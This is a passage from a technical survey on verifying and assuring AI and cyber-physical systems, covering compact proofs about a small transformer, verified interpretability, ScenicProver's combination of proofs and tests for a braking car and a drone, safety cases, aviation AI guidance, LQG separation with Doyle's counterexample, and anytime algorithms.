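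Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes an enormous amount of computation and no understanding of the network. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. A good explanation of the network should make it possible to prove a high lower bound on accuracy with much less computation than running every input.

Gross and colleagues' test case was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with one layer and only about 8,300 weights. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all and compare the result with shorter proofs. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

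All the models learned much the same procedure. The layer divides its attention among the four numbers, and each number gets about 3.4 times as much as a number smaller by 1 would. For example, 40 gets about 480 times as much attention as 35. The layer then copies the number with the largest share to the output. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies, which use it to different degrees. Each strategy pairs a program that computes a bound from a model's weights with a proof that the bound is always valid. The table gives the averages over all 151 models.

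| Strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the attention pattern as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two effects | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on a mathematical property of a single attention layer, which guarantees that a model that is right on certain simpler inputs is also right on the inputs that mix them. The simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are therefore at most 64³ (262,144) combinations to check, and for each one the proof assumes the least favourable order.

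The third strategy avoids checking all these combinations by grouping all the numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst about them. It can do this because small numbers get so little attention. This takes much less computation, but the guarantee drops by 25 percentage points, even though the models are as accurate as before.

The gap between the last two rows has the same cause as the factor of 1,024. Both strategies add two effects that depend on the same number. The cruder strategy finds the worst case for each effect separately, so the number can take a different value in each. The better one moves the shared number's average influence into one of the effects, which restores most of the relation between them and doubles the guarantee.

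The bound also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. Some of the proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern that rises with the size of the number. The more this pattern dominated the scores, the tighter the guarantee was for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation.

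### Why leftover noise defeats short proofs

In these models, the attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights. The product is very close to the single rising pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. Reducing each table to its main pattern before multiplying would save work and add little error. But when Gross and colleagues tried to prove that the error was small, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy they could guarantee was too low to be useful.

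The leftover parts of the tables are a problem because they have no known structure. Suppose a calculation leaves 10,000 small errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01, with no pattern in the signs. Their sum is typically about 1 or −1 because they mostly cancel, but in the worst case, where all the signs agree, it is 100 or −100. We can rule out the worst case by adding up the errors, but this takes 10,000 steps, which a short proof is meant to avoid. If the signs alternated, we could show in one sentence that the sum is zero. We can't do this when the signs have no pattern, and each layer of a deep network adds more such errors.

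A low bound can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it is right about everything except why the noise is harmless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason, understandable to humans, why the noise doesn't build up. One option they suggest is to estimate the typical case instead of the worst case. This would probably give much better figures for random inputs like theirs, but it would no longer be a guarantee, and an attacker who chooses the inputs could look for cases in which the errors add up.

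### Larger models

Better explanations can improve the bounds without lengthening the proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wilson Wu and colleagues showed this for small networks that compute the operations of mathematical groups. This was hard to extend to larger models mainly because researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. The paper describes a way to automate this work with a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the values in many layers of the first network with one shared list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning.

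The proof bounds the error layer by layer. The error after a layer is at most the error before it times the most the layer can amplify a disturbance, plus a new error because the features describe the layer imperfectly. If the initial error were zero and every layer could double a disturbance and added a new error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers would be 10.23.

The test model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which has 33 million weights and writes simple children's stories. The method gave useful bounds inside individual layers, but none for the whole model. Part of the error comes from features that act on the same unit at once. An extra penalty in the crosscoder's training reduced this overlap. For a middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit then preserved 63% of the performance that the crosscoder could reproduce, compared with 10% without the penalty. But even with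 all their features, crosscoders described the last layer much less well than the first.

Verifiers can also check whether a simplified network matches the original. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that produce nearly the same output as the full network when the other components have fixed values. They feed the same input to the network and the circuit, and use a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs over a whole range of inputs. On standard image networks, their circuits were proven to match the network throughout that range, whereas circuits found by testing samples could stop matching after tiny changes to the input.

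They also show why it is hard to find the smallest circuit by removing one component at a time. Suppose three components contribute 5, 3 and −3 to an output of 5. Removing the 3 or the −3 alone changes the output, so both seem essential, but removing them together changes nothing. A similar complication in real networks is the hydra effect, in which other components make up for one that a researcher has disabled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions this effect among the limits of current methods and describes a clear gap between explaining a model's mechanism and guaranteeing its safety.

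Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verification to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has about 124 million weights. Researchers usually interpret such a model through simpler networks trained to imitate its layers with a few readable features. These networks can match a layer on ordinary sentences but fail on a paraphrase. In one example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen concerned pathogens, but after a small rewording they concerned workplace culture. A safety check that relied on those features would have let the reworded request through.

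Ladner and Althoff take every version of a sentence made by replacing words with synonyms and enclose the resulting internal values in a continuous set. A verifier then computes an upper limit on the difference between the layer and its stand-in over this set, and a search for bad cases gives a lower limit. Both limits rise in later layers, so the mismatch there is not just a result of loose bounds. Retraining the stand-in for a middle layer to make verification easier lowered the upper limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features for a sentence were certain to remain among the strongest for every version. This is partly because GPT-2 is sensitive to synonyms. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases.

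The proofs for the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers bound the accuracy of the whole network over every possible input. GPT-2 has about 15,000 times as many weights, and its proofs bound only the mismatch between one layer and its stand-in, for inputs near particular sentences. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's set of possible inputs from values observed at that layer, because current verifiers cannot propagate the original set through the full model. Each layer's guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the earlier layers that nobody has yet proved.

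## Combining proofs, tests and assumptions into a case for the whole system

A manufacturer preparing an assurance case for the braking car has a proof for the controller, mostly test results for the camera network, and a supplier's specification for the radar. The regulator wants one figure for the whole car, so the manufacturer has to work out what figure this uneven evidence supports.

### How far testing goes

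A car that occasionally crashes can still complete 10,000 simulated drives without a collision. If the car succeeds with probability p on each drive, and the drives are independent, it completes n drives in a row with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.9993 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.001. A car with a success rate of 99.93% would therefore pass the whole test about once in a thousand attempts, and a worse car would pass it less often. Passing the test thus supports a success rate of at least 99.93% with 99.9% confidence. This confidence level means that if many teams calculated bounds in this way, at least 99.9% of the bounds would be correct.

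When some drives fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 99.9% confidence, the bound is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 0.001.

The number of drives needed grows in proportion to the reliability the manufacturer wants to claim. Showing a failure rate of at most one in a thousand takes about 6,900 clean drives, one in a million takes about 6.9 million, and one in a billion takes about 7 billion. Aviation engineers use one in a billion per flight hour as a target for catastrophic failures of airliner systems. All the drives have to use the same version of the car, and they have to be a random sample of the conditions it will meet, so clean drives in sunshine give no bound on the failure rate in snow.

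### Adding up the ways to fail

Suppose tests show that the perception system meets its contract on at least 98% of drives and the brakes meet theirs on at least 99%. Perception then fails on at most 2% of drives and the brakes on at most 1%, so at most 3% of drives have a failure and both contracts hold on at least 97%. In general, if two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

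This rule is called the union bound, and it holds however the failures are related. If perception and brakes failed independently, both would work on 0.98 × 0.99 = 97.02% of drives, which is barely above the bound of 97%. The gap is larger when failures tend to coincide. If the brakes failed only on drives where perception had also failed, both would work on 98%.

Each of the two bounds could also be wrong. If both have 99.9% confidence and the evidence for one is independent of the evidence for the other, the probability that both are right is at least 0.999², or about 99.8%. Vin and colleagues assume this independence in ScenicProver, their verification tool. The assumption barely changes the result at such high confidence, because the union bound gives 99.8% without it.

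Both percentages must also refer to the same distribution of drives, which is a more demanding condition. If a supplier's brakes passed 99% of stops on a dry test track, the manufacturer cannot use that 99% in a calculation about driving in all weathers.

The failure probabilities allowed for each contract add up, so twenty contracts that each hold with probability 0.999 guarantee only 0.98 for the whole system. To guarantee 0.999, each contract would need 0.99995, which takes about 138,000 runs without a failure per contract, or 2.8 million in total. Testing the whole system directly to 0.999 takes 6,900. Testing only the components can therefore require 400 times as many runs, although a run of one component may be much cheaper than a run of the whole car. Dividing the system is worthwhile when some of the contracts have proofs, which use up none of the allowed failure probability, or when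 the manufacturer can reuse the evidence.

### How ScenicProver builds a case

ScenicProver automates this bookkeeping. The user describes the surroundings in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language for random scenes. A program might specify how often it rains and how wide the car in front is likely to be. A simulator then runs each scene to produce a trace.

The tool expresses every kind of evidence as a lower bound on the probability that a random trace satisfies a contract. Simulation gives a Clopper–Pearson bound. A proof gives a bound of 1 if the proof checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. For an assumption, the user enters a probability and a confidence. This common form lets the tool combine a proof with a test result by a fixed rule.

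For the braking car, the analysis has six steps:

1. **Components.** The perception system has a radar, a laser sensor, a camera, and a filter that outputs the median of their three distance estimates. The control system has an ordinary throttle controller and a safety filter that can override it.
2. **Contracts.** The estimate is always within 0.1 m of the true distance, an estimate below the danger threshold triggers full braking, and full braking reduces the speed by a fixed amount at each time step. The top-level requirement is that the gap always stays above 5 m.
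3. **Assumptions.** The radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser is equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. These stand for suppliers' guarantees. The brakes keep their contract with a probability of at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence, as if someone had tested them separately. The camera has no guarantee.
4. **Proofs.** Vin and colleagues proved the safety filter's contract in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They also proved that the contracts together imply the top-level requirement.
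5. **Simulation.** The tool tests the perception system in the scenes that the suppliers' guarantees do not cover.
6. **Combination.** The tool merges the results for the two groups of scenes, then applies the union bound to perception and brakes.

Because of the median filter, the suppliers' guarantees for the radar and the laser are enough to prove the perception contract whenever both apply. The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so if the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 m of the truth, the median is too, however wrong the camera's estimate is. Both guarantees apply in about 35% of the scenes, so the tool can run all its simulations on the other 65%.

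To join the two groups, Vin and colleagues introduce an operation called weak merge. The merged contract assumes that at least one of the two original assumptions holds, and promises that at least one of the two guarantees does. That would be a poor bargain if the guarantees were different, but here they are identical. In return, the probabilities combine as a weighted average instead of by the union bound. If a fraction q of the scenes falls in the first group, the merged contract holds with a probability of at least

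q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂.

The simulated group has a bound of 93.34%, from 197 failures in 3,643 valid drives. With p₁ = 1 and q = 0.35, the average is about 95.7%. In practice q is not known exactly, so the tool draws scenes at random, counts those covered by the guarantees as successes without simulating them, and simulates the rest. This works because the weather and the width of the other car are known from the start of each scene. The bound for perception is then 95.59%. Subtracting one percentage point for the brakes leaves 94.59% for the whole car, with 99.8% confidence.

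The second case is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay more than 1 m from both the wall and the floor, and it must also move closer whenever it is far enough away, so it cannot meet the requirement by hovering. It estimates its position by satellite and by tracking features on the ground with a camera. The satellite method is assumed to be accurate to 0.3 m when reception is good, and the camera method to 0.3 m when the horizontal wind is at most 6 m/s. Another assumed contract limits how far the drone's movement can differ from its commands, and applies only in moderate crosswinds and vertical winds. All these conditions hold in 53% of the scenes.

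The table compares both analyses with baselines that had the same eight hours of simulation but did not use the suppliers' guarantees.

| | Braking car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes that needed no simulation | 35% | 53% |
| Bound without the guarantees | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Bound with the guarantees | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates each theorem from the contracts and Lean checks the proof, so if the agent makes a mistake, Lean should reject the proof rather than allow a false guarantee. A person still has to check that the contracts express the right requirement.

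### What the two results depend on

The drone's result is easy to interpret because no simulated flight failed. The baseline simulated 1,752 flights. The analysis with assumed contracts simulated 1,738 and used the contracts to count another 1,980 scenes as successes, so its bound is the same as if 3,718 flights had been simulated without a failure. After four hours, this analysis gave a bound of 99.64%, already higher than the baseline's after eight.

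The improvement therefore depends on assumptions that the study did not test. The drone's case assumes that three contracts always hold under their rated conditions. One contract covers each method of finding the drone's position, and one covers its movement. If each held in only 99.9% of scenes under those conditions, the overall bound would fall from 99.81% to about 99.65%, and roughly three quarters of the improvement would disappear.

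Even with perfect guarantees, skipping 53% of the scenes only about halves the work. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion would still take more than 3 billion simulated flights, or around 1,700 years on the same equipment at the study's rate of about 16 seconds per flight. Proofs would have to cover nearly all the scenes to reduce this by orders of magnitude, but the hard cases for a learned component are usually the ones without a proof.

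The comparison is harder to interpret for the car than for the drone, whose baseline tested the top-level requirement itself. Vin and colleagues describe the car's baseline as testing the whole system, but their published assurance case shows that the baseline simulated only the perception contract and then subtracted one point for the assumption about the brakes. A drive failed if the estimate was ever wrong by more than 0.1 m. Most errors of that size would not bring the car within 5 m of the one ahead, so a test that measured the gap directly might well have supported a much higher figure.

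The published counts for the car are also inconsistent. In the analysis with the guarantees, all the failures came from scenes that the guarantees do not cover. If the covered scenes are free of failures, the failure rate over all scenes should be about 3.6%. The baseline simulated both kinds of scene, and 220 of its 3,594 valid drives (6.1%) failed. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes break its guarantee under its rated conditions, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way.

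This affects the size of the gain. With a failure rate of 3.6%, the baseline would have reached about 94.4%, and the guarantees would have added about 0.2 points instead of 3. It also affects the claim that ScenicProver gave a better bound in 15 minutes than the baseline did in 8 hours, because at a failure rate of 6.1%, no amount of extra simulation would have brought the baseline much above 93%.

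Neither case includes a trained neural network. The car's camera is a formula that adds a small random error to the true distance, and the drone's position estimates are also true values with errors added. The studies show that the tool can combine evidence about a component without looking inside it, but not what bound a real camera network would get. The result also applies only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

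### When the assumption is a probability

In ScenicProver, each drive either satisfies a contract or breaks it. Some components rely on looser assumptions. A radio receiver, for example, may work well enough if most messages reach it, so one lost message does not violate its assumption. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) provides assume-guarantee rules for contracts of this kind. A probabilistic automaton is a state machine in which an action can have several outcomes with stated probabilities, and the choice of action may be left open.

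Their example joins a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver. A verifier establishes three facts separately:

- The sender faces a collision with a probability below 0.1.
- If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with a probability of at least 0.8.
- If the probability of a broadcast is at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with a probability of at least 0.7.

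The rule then gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the message arrives in the joined system. No further subtraction is needed, because each promise already includes the failures before it. For example, a receiver that catches seven of every eight broadcasts would meet its promise, since 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7.

The probabilities can also be formulas that contain unknown quantities, such as the level of interference, and the conclusion then holds for a whole range of values. These problems are much harder to compute than ones with fixed probabilities, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of components, so checking the components one at a time could save a great deal of computation. Mertens and colleagues add a rule for showing, from the components alone, that the result for the whole system only rises, or only falls, as an unknown quantity increases. When this holds,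 the verifier needs to check just the worst value in the range.

These rules require an automaton for every component. A camera network does not come with one, but error counts like those Watson and colleagues collected for the taxiing aeroplane can provide an approximation. The mathematics also treats the components' random outcomes as independent, because it multiplies their probabilities when the components take a step together. If fog disturbs both the camera and the laser, the model has to represent the fog explicitly, or the joint probability of failure will be too low.

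### Which assumptions researchers write down

Every guarantee so far applies first to a model of a system. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) define an assumption as the link between such a guarantee and the real world. If the model has a property, and the assumption holds for the real system in its environment, then the real system has that property too.

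To find out which assumptions researchers state, one study reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time protection of systems with physical parts. It extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each with one or more subjects.

| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The model, including any neural network | 53.8% |
| External conditions, such as other road users | 19.0% |
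| Physical behaviour, timing and starting states | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common type of guarantee, with 27% of the labels. Assumptions about perception were less prominent for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, even though a car must detect an obstacle to avoid it. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare. Most papers that used a network treated it as an ordinary mathematical function and did not state what they required of it.

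These shares count only what the papers state. Li and colleagues note that some assumptions about perception and timing may be built into the models, where this count misses them. An engineer who wants to reuse a result still has to discover any such assumption, such as a model that gives the controller the exact distance to every obstacle.

Assumptions about sensing can be precise. For example, the guarantee in one surveyed paper requires that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. An engineer can test this on a real sensor and monitor it during use, which they couldn't do with an unstated belief that the sensor is reliable.

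ScenicProver does well by this standard. Its printed assurance case lists each sensor's rated conditions beside the result they support, so a reviewer can see that the radar's guarantee excludes narrow vehicles such as motorcycles. As in other examples in the survey, safety also depends on where the system starts. The car's guarantee assumes that the car begins at a standstill with a sufficient gap, and the drone's assumes that the drone begins at least 5.5 m from the wall and 5 m from the floor.

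### Reusing evidence about a component

In safety-critical industries, an assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. It contains evidence, such as test reports and proofs, and an argument that this evidence shows the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, point out that producing and checking the evidence for safety-critical software costs far more than writing the code. Reusing a component therefore saves relatively little unless its evidence can be reused too.

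Modular safety cases are meant to make this possible. *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering* (Conmy and Bate, 2014) describes how to build one with Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing an argument as a diagram. A claim such as "the software is acceptably safe" is at the top, supported by smaller claims, with the evidence at the bottom. In the modular version, each component has its own diagram, with some claims that other diagrams can use and some that it needs but cannot support itself.

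Assembling the case means matching the claims that one diagram relies on with claims that another supports, much as a contract's assumption has to match a neighbour's guarantee. Software like Pacti can compare inequalities, but most of these claims are in ordinary language, so engineers have to judge whether they match. For example, one component may need "secure communication", while another offers a particular encryption method. The engineers decide whether that method is secure enough and record their reasons in a separate document that joins the two diagrams.

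They also have to judge the evidence itself. Conmy and Bate recommend that each component's argument record how thorough the tests were, whether the testers were competent, and which version of the component they tested. A figure such as 99.9% confidence allows for an unlucky sample, but not for weak tests, incompetent testers or testing the wrong version.

Conmy and Bate also describe how two industries treat reuse. In aviation, the guidance document DO-297 covers aircraft computers that run many functions on shared hardware. An authority can approve the data about a component, which makes the data easier to reuse, but the authority issues certificates only for aircraft and engines. Developers who expect to reuse a component have to describe in depth its limitations and their assumptions about its use.

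The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a generic part as a "safety element out of context", without a particular vehicle in mind, as long as the supplier defines its assumptions about the part's use and surroundings. The standard notes that these assumptions may not match the actual vehicle, but according to Conmy and Bate, it does not explain how to determine whether a mismatch affects the vehicle's safety.

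### Why authorities approve the whole aircraft

In contract theory, a system meets its top-level requirement if every component meets its contract and the contracts together imply that requirement. Graydon and Bate give several reasons why it is still not enough for an authority to approve the components and check their composition. Their example is a system that estimates the fuel level in heavy road vehicles.

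The software that filters the fuel readings has no mass or energy, so it can only hurt people indirectly. If it overestimates the fuel, the driver may run out and lose engine power, which makes some large vehicles hard to control. In another vehicle, the same error might only cause a delay. An engineer can measure the error by examining the software alone, but needs to know the vehicle to decide how much error is acceptable.

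The supplier of a general-purpose component therefore has to guess which properties its customers will need. It can analyse several example vehicles or ask customers, but a later vehicle may still need a property that the contract does not guarantee.

The list of assumptions may also be incomplete. A formal model can leave out a relevant part of reality, and software developers cannot reliably list everything their code depends on. This is a serious objection to applying contract theorems directly. The theorems are correct, but a component may need more than its written assumptions cover.

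The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, is the standard example. The rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked reliably. Ariane 5 had a different flight path, on which one value became too large for the space the software reserved for it. The guidance system shut down and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Conmy and Bate note that the reused systems received little extra testing because they were unchanged.

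For these reasons, Graydon and Bate would let developers reuse a component's safety argument only under three conditions. The property its supplier demonstrated must be at least as strong as the one the new system needs. The documented assumptions must hold. Analysts must also search the new system for anything else that could undermine the evidence, which they cannot do by examining the component's contract.

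Some evidence needs repeating even when the source code stays the same. Graydon and Bate expect developers to rerun a sensor program's tests if they compile it for a new microcontroller. Under a denotational semantics, the program has the same meaning on both chips, but the vehicle runs the compiled code, and the old tests were run on different compiled code.

An authority that certifies a whole aircraft can still use evidence about its separate components. It can accept a component's test results and concentrate on how the component behaves in that aircraft. How much work this avoids depends on how precisely the developers can state the conditions under which the results apply. For a speed sensor, those might be ranges of temperature and pressure, but for a neural network that processes camera images, the developers would have to describe the scenes in which it works, which is much harder.

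### Aviation guidance on machine learning in late 2026

Certification of ordinary aircraft software relies heavily on traceability. Developers have to connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. For a trained network, an authority also has to assess the data and the methods used to validate the model. The US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart are still developing guidance on how to do this.

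The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI systems into levels by the role people play. At Level 1, the system helps a person gather information or make a decision. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, setting out general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace, a news site, the rules cover Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from fixed datasets. EASA intends to extend them to other techniques, including generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

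Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. At the time of the first proposal, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue the second in 2026.

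In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its latest AI concept paper for consultation. The draft covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, so EASA's technical guidance now has a broader scope than its proposed rules.

The industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart. The document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group plans to follow it in June 2027 with worked use cases and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

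## Deriving the behaviour of an agent from its parts

An assurance case for the braking car limits what the car may do. If AI were well-founded in Russell's sense, its builders could also derive how a whole agent will act. In the boldest version of this idea, an agent consists of beliefs (a probability for each possible state of the world), goals (a utility for each outcome) and a planner that chooses actions. If the planner always picks the action with the highest expected utility, the beliefs, the utilities and the predicted effects of each action determine its choice, except when actions tie.

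That is true almost by definition, but it does not let engineers design the parts separately. A good plan must allow for what the agent may learn later, so the planner generally needs the whole probability distribution and a model of how future readings will change it. But in one important class of problems, a single best estimate is enough.

### The separation principle

Suppose wind has blown a drone off its route, and a Kalman filter estimates that it is 4 m to the right, with variance P. The controller can command a sideways move u, and the cost is the square of the remaining offset plus the square of the move. If the controller knew the offset was exactly 4 m, the cost would be (4 + u)² + u², which is lowest at u = −2. Because the offset is uncertain, the expected cost is (4 + u)² + u² + P. P is the same for every u, so the best move is still 2 m to the left.

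The argument extends to many steps because commands do not affect the filter's later variances. A command moves the true position and the filter's prediction by the same amount, so the error in the estimate stays the same. The filter's variance formula uses neither the readings nor the commands. Uncertainty therefore adds a fixed amount to the total cost, and the controller can minimise the rest by treating each estimate as the true position.

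This result is the separation principle. Engineers can design the best estimator without knowing the costs, and the best controller without knowing how noisy the sensors are. When they join the two, no other system has a lower expected cost. The standard version has four conditions:

- The next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, plus noise. The sensor readings are a linear function of the state, plus noise.
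- The noise follows normal (Gaussian) distributions, and the commands do not affect its size.
- The cost is quadratic, so it consists of squares and products of the state variables and commands.
- The estimator knows the model, the noise levels and every past command.

Engineers call this the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. In their lecture slides *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström list the space programme and aircraft design among its applications, and note that good models are often available in those fields.

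If there is a wall 5 m to the right of the route, the cost is no longer quadratic, and the controller needs more than the estimate of 4 m. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the drone is almost certainly clear of the wall. With a standard deviation of 2 m, the same normal distribution puts 31% of the probability beyond the wall, so the drone should move further away. The principle also fails if the drone's camera works better near the ground. Flying lower then reduces the variance of later estimates, so the controller has to weigh the detour against the better view.

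### Doyle's counterexample

When all four conditions hold, the joined system is optimal for the model. Real equipment never matches a model exactly, so engineers also want to know how much model error the system can tolerate before it becomes unstable, meaning that small deviations grow instead of shrinking.

Bernhardsson and Åström give the standard result for a controller that receives the exact state and uses the usual form of the quadratic cost: the system stays stable if its commands have anything from half their intended effect to an unlimited multiple of it. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such margin is guaranteed when the controller relies on a Kalman filter's estimate of the state instead.

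Doyle proved this with an example that has only two state variables:

- x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
- x₂′ = x₂ + u + w
- y = x₁ + v

The prime marks a rate of change, u is the command, w is a random disturbance of strength σ, and y is a sensor reading with noise v of strength 1. The cost accumulates at the rate q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q penalizes deviations more heavily relative to effort.

The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimates, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects each estimate by d times the difference between the actual and predicted readings, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Suppose the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. If the controller knows the exact state, the system is stable whenever m is greater than 2/f. If the controller uses the filter's estimates instead, the system is unstable whenever (m − 1) × d × f is greater than 1.

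| q and σ | With the exact state, stable if the actuator's strength is above | With the filter, unstable if the actuator's strength is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 105.6% |
| 100 | 16% | 100.7% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 100.01% |

As q and σ grow, the controller tolerates a wider range of errors on its own but a narrower range with the filter. For any margin, however small, some values of q and σ give the joined system a smaller one. In the last row, an actuator that is 1% too weak also makes the joined system unstable. The system in Doyle's example is unstable without control, but he notes that similar examples exist for systems that are stable without it.

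The cause is the assumption in the separation argument that a command moves the true state and the prediction by the same amount. If the actuator is 6% too strong, every command gives an extra push that the filter does not predict. The push creates an error in the estimate, and the next command depends on that error. This creates a feedback loop that multiplies the model error, m − 1, by both d and f. The loop does not exist when the model is correct, so neither design calculation accounts for it.

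Optimality composed because it is defined relative to one model, which the controller and the filter share. Robustness concerns how the system behaves when reality differs from that model. In contract terms, the controller guarantees a wide margin on the assumption that it receives the true state. The filter supplies only an estimate, which gets worse when the model is wrong, and that is when the system needs the margin.

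An engineer can still build a robust LQG system, but cannot infer its robustness from the controller's. Doyle concludes that designers have to test the margins of each design. He also suggests adding fictitious noise to the model used to design the filter, which makes the filter less accurate under the original model but may make the whole system more robust.

### Dividing time between seeing and planning

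The separation principle gives the planner a formula for the best command. Most planning problems have no such formula, and a robot that searches for the best plan may find it too late. Its behaviour then depends on how long it searches, as well as on its beliefs and goals.

Anytime algorithms, which Thomas Dean, Eric Horvitz and others introduced in the late 1980s, give better results the longer they run. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, describes a way to combine them that he developed with Russell. Each module has a conditional performance profile, a function that gives its expected output quality for each input quality and running time. A program called a compiler uses these profiles to divide the available time between the modules.

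In Zilberstein's simplest example, running one module for time t gives a result of quality 1 − e^(−at), another gives 1 − e^(−bt), and the quality of the whole is the sum. The best division gives both modules the same rate of improvement at the moment they stop. Otherwise, moving a little time to the one that is improving faster would raise the total. For a total time T, the first module should therefore get

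(ln a − ln b + bT) / (a + b).

If a = 4, b = 1 and T = 2 seconds, the first module gets 0.68 seconds and the second gets 1.32. The total quality is 1.67, compared with 1.61 for an equal split. The faster module gets less time because its quality levels off sooner. If T is less than about 0.35 seconds, the formula gives the slower module a negative amount of time, so the faster one should get all of it.

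For larger programs, finding the best division is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Zilberstein instead computes a profile for each module from the profiles of its immediate inputs, then treats the result as a single module in the next calculation. This takes time proportional to the size of the program and still gives the best division if better inputs always give better outputs, no module has more than a fixed number of inputs, and no two modules share an intermediate result. A car breaks the last condition if its obstacle detector and lane finder use the same cleaned-up image. Separate profiles for the two branches would each include the time for cleaning the image, although the car cleans it only once.

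Zilberstein and Russell applied the method to robot navigation in *Anytime Sensing Planning and Action* (1993). The vision module's quality is the probability that it correctly labels a position as free or blocked. The planner's quality is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the robot takes. Zilberstein reports that in simulation, the planner took about 30% as long as a standard search and found paths about 10% longer than the shortest.

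The robot can also revise the schedule as it goes. If the vision module produces an unusually clear map, a monitor can recalculate how much time to give the planner. When the situation changes unpredictably, the monitor keeps comparing the expected benefit of more computation with the loss from delay, and stops the computation when the loss is greater. This rule is optimal if the benefit of each extra moment of computation falls over time and the loss it causes rises.

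Some algorithms need to know their time limit in advance and may return nothing if stopped early. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) showed how to make any such algorithm interruptible. One way is to run it with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn, keeping the latest finished result. An interruption just before 15 seconds leaves the result of the 4-second run, so the system has taken almost four times as long as the original algorithm would to reach the same quality. In a fault-diagnosis program that used this conversion, the actual slowdown was about a factor of two.

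A profile of expected quality gives an average, which may not be enough to predict whether the next module will work. Suppose a planner works only with maps of quality 0.75 or more, and the vision module produces maps of quality 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The average quality is 0.8, which is above the planner's threshold, but the planner fails half the time. Zilberstein's monitoring method therefore uses the full distribution of quality. It still maximises expected performance and does not guarantee that any particular plan is safe.

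### Subtasks with entry and exit conditions

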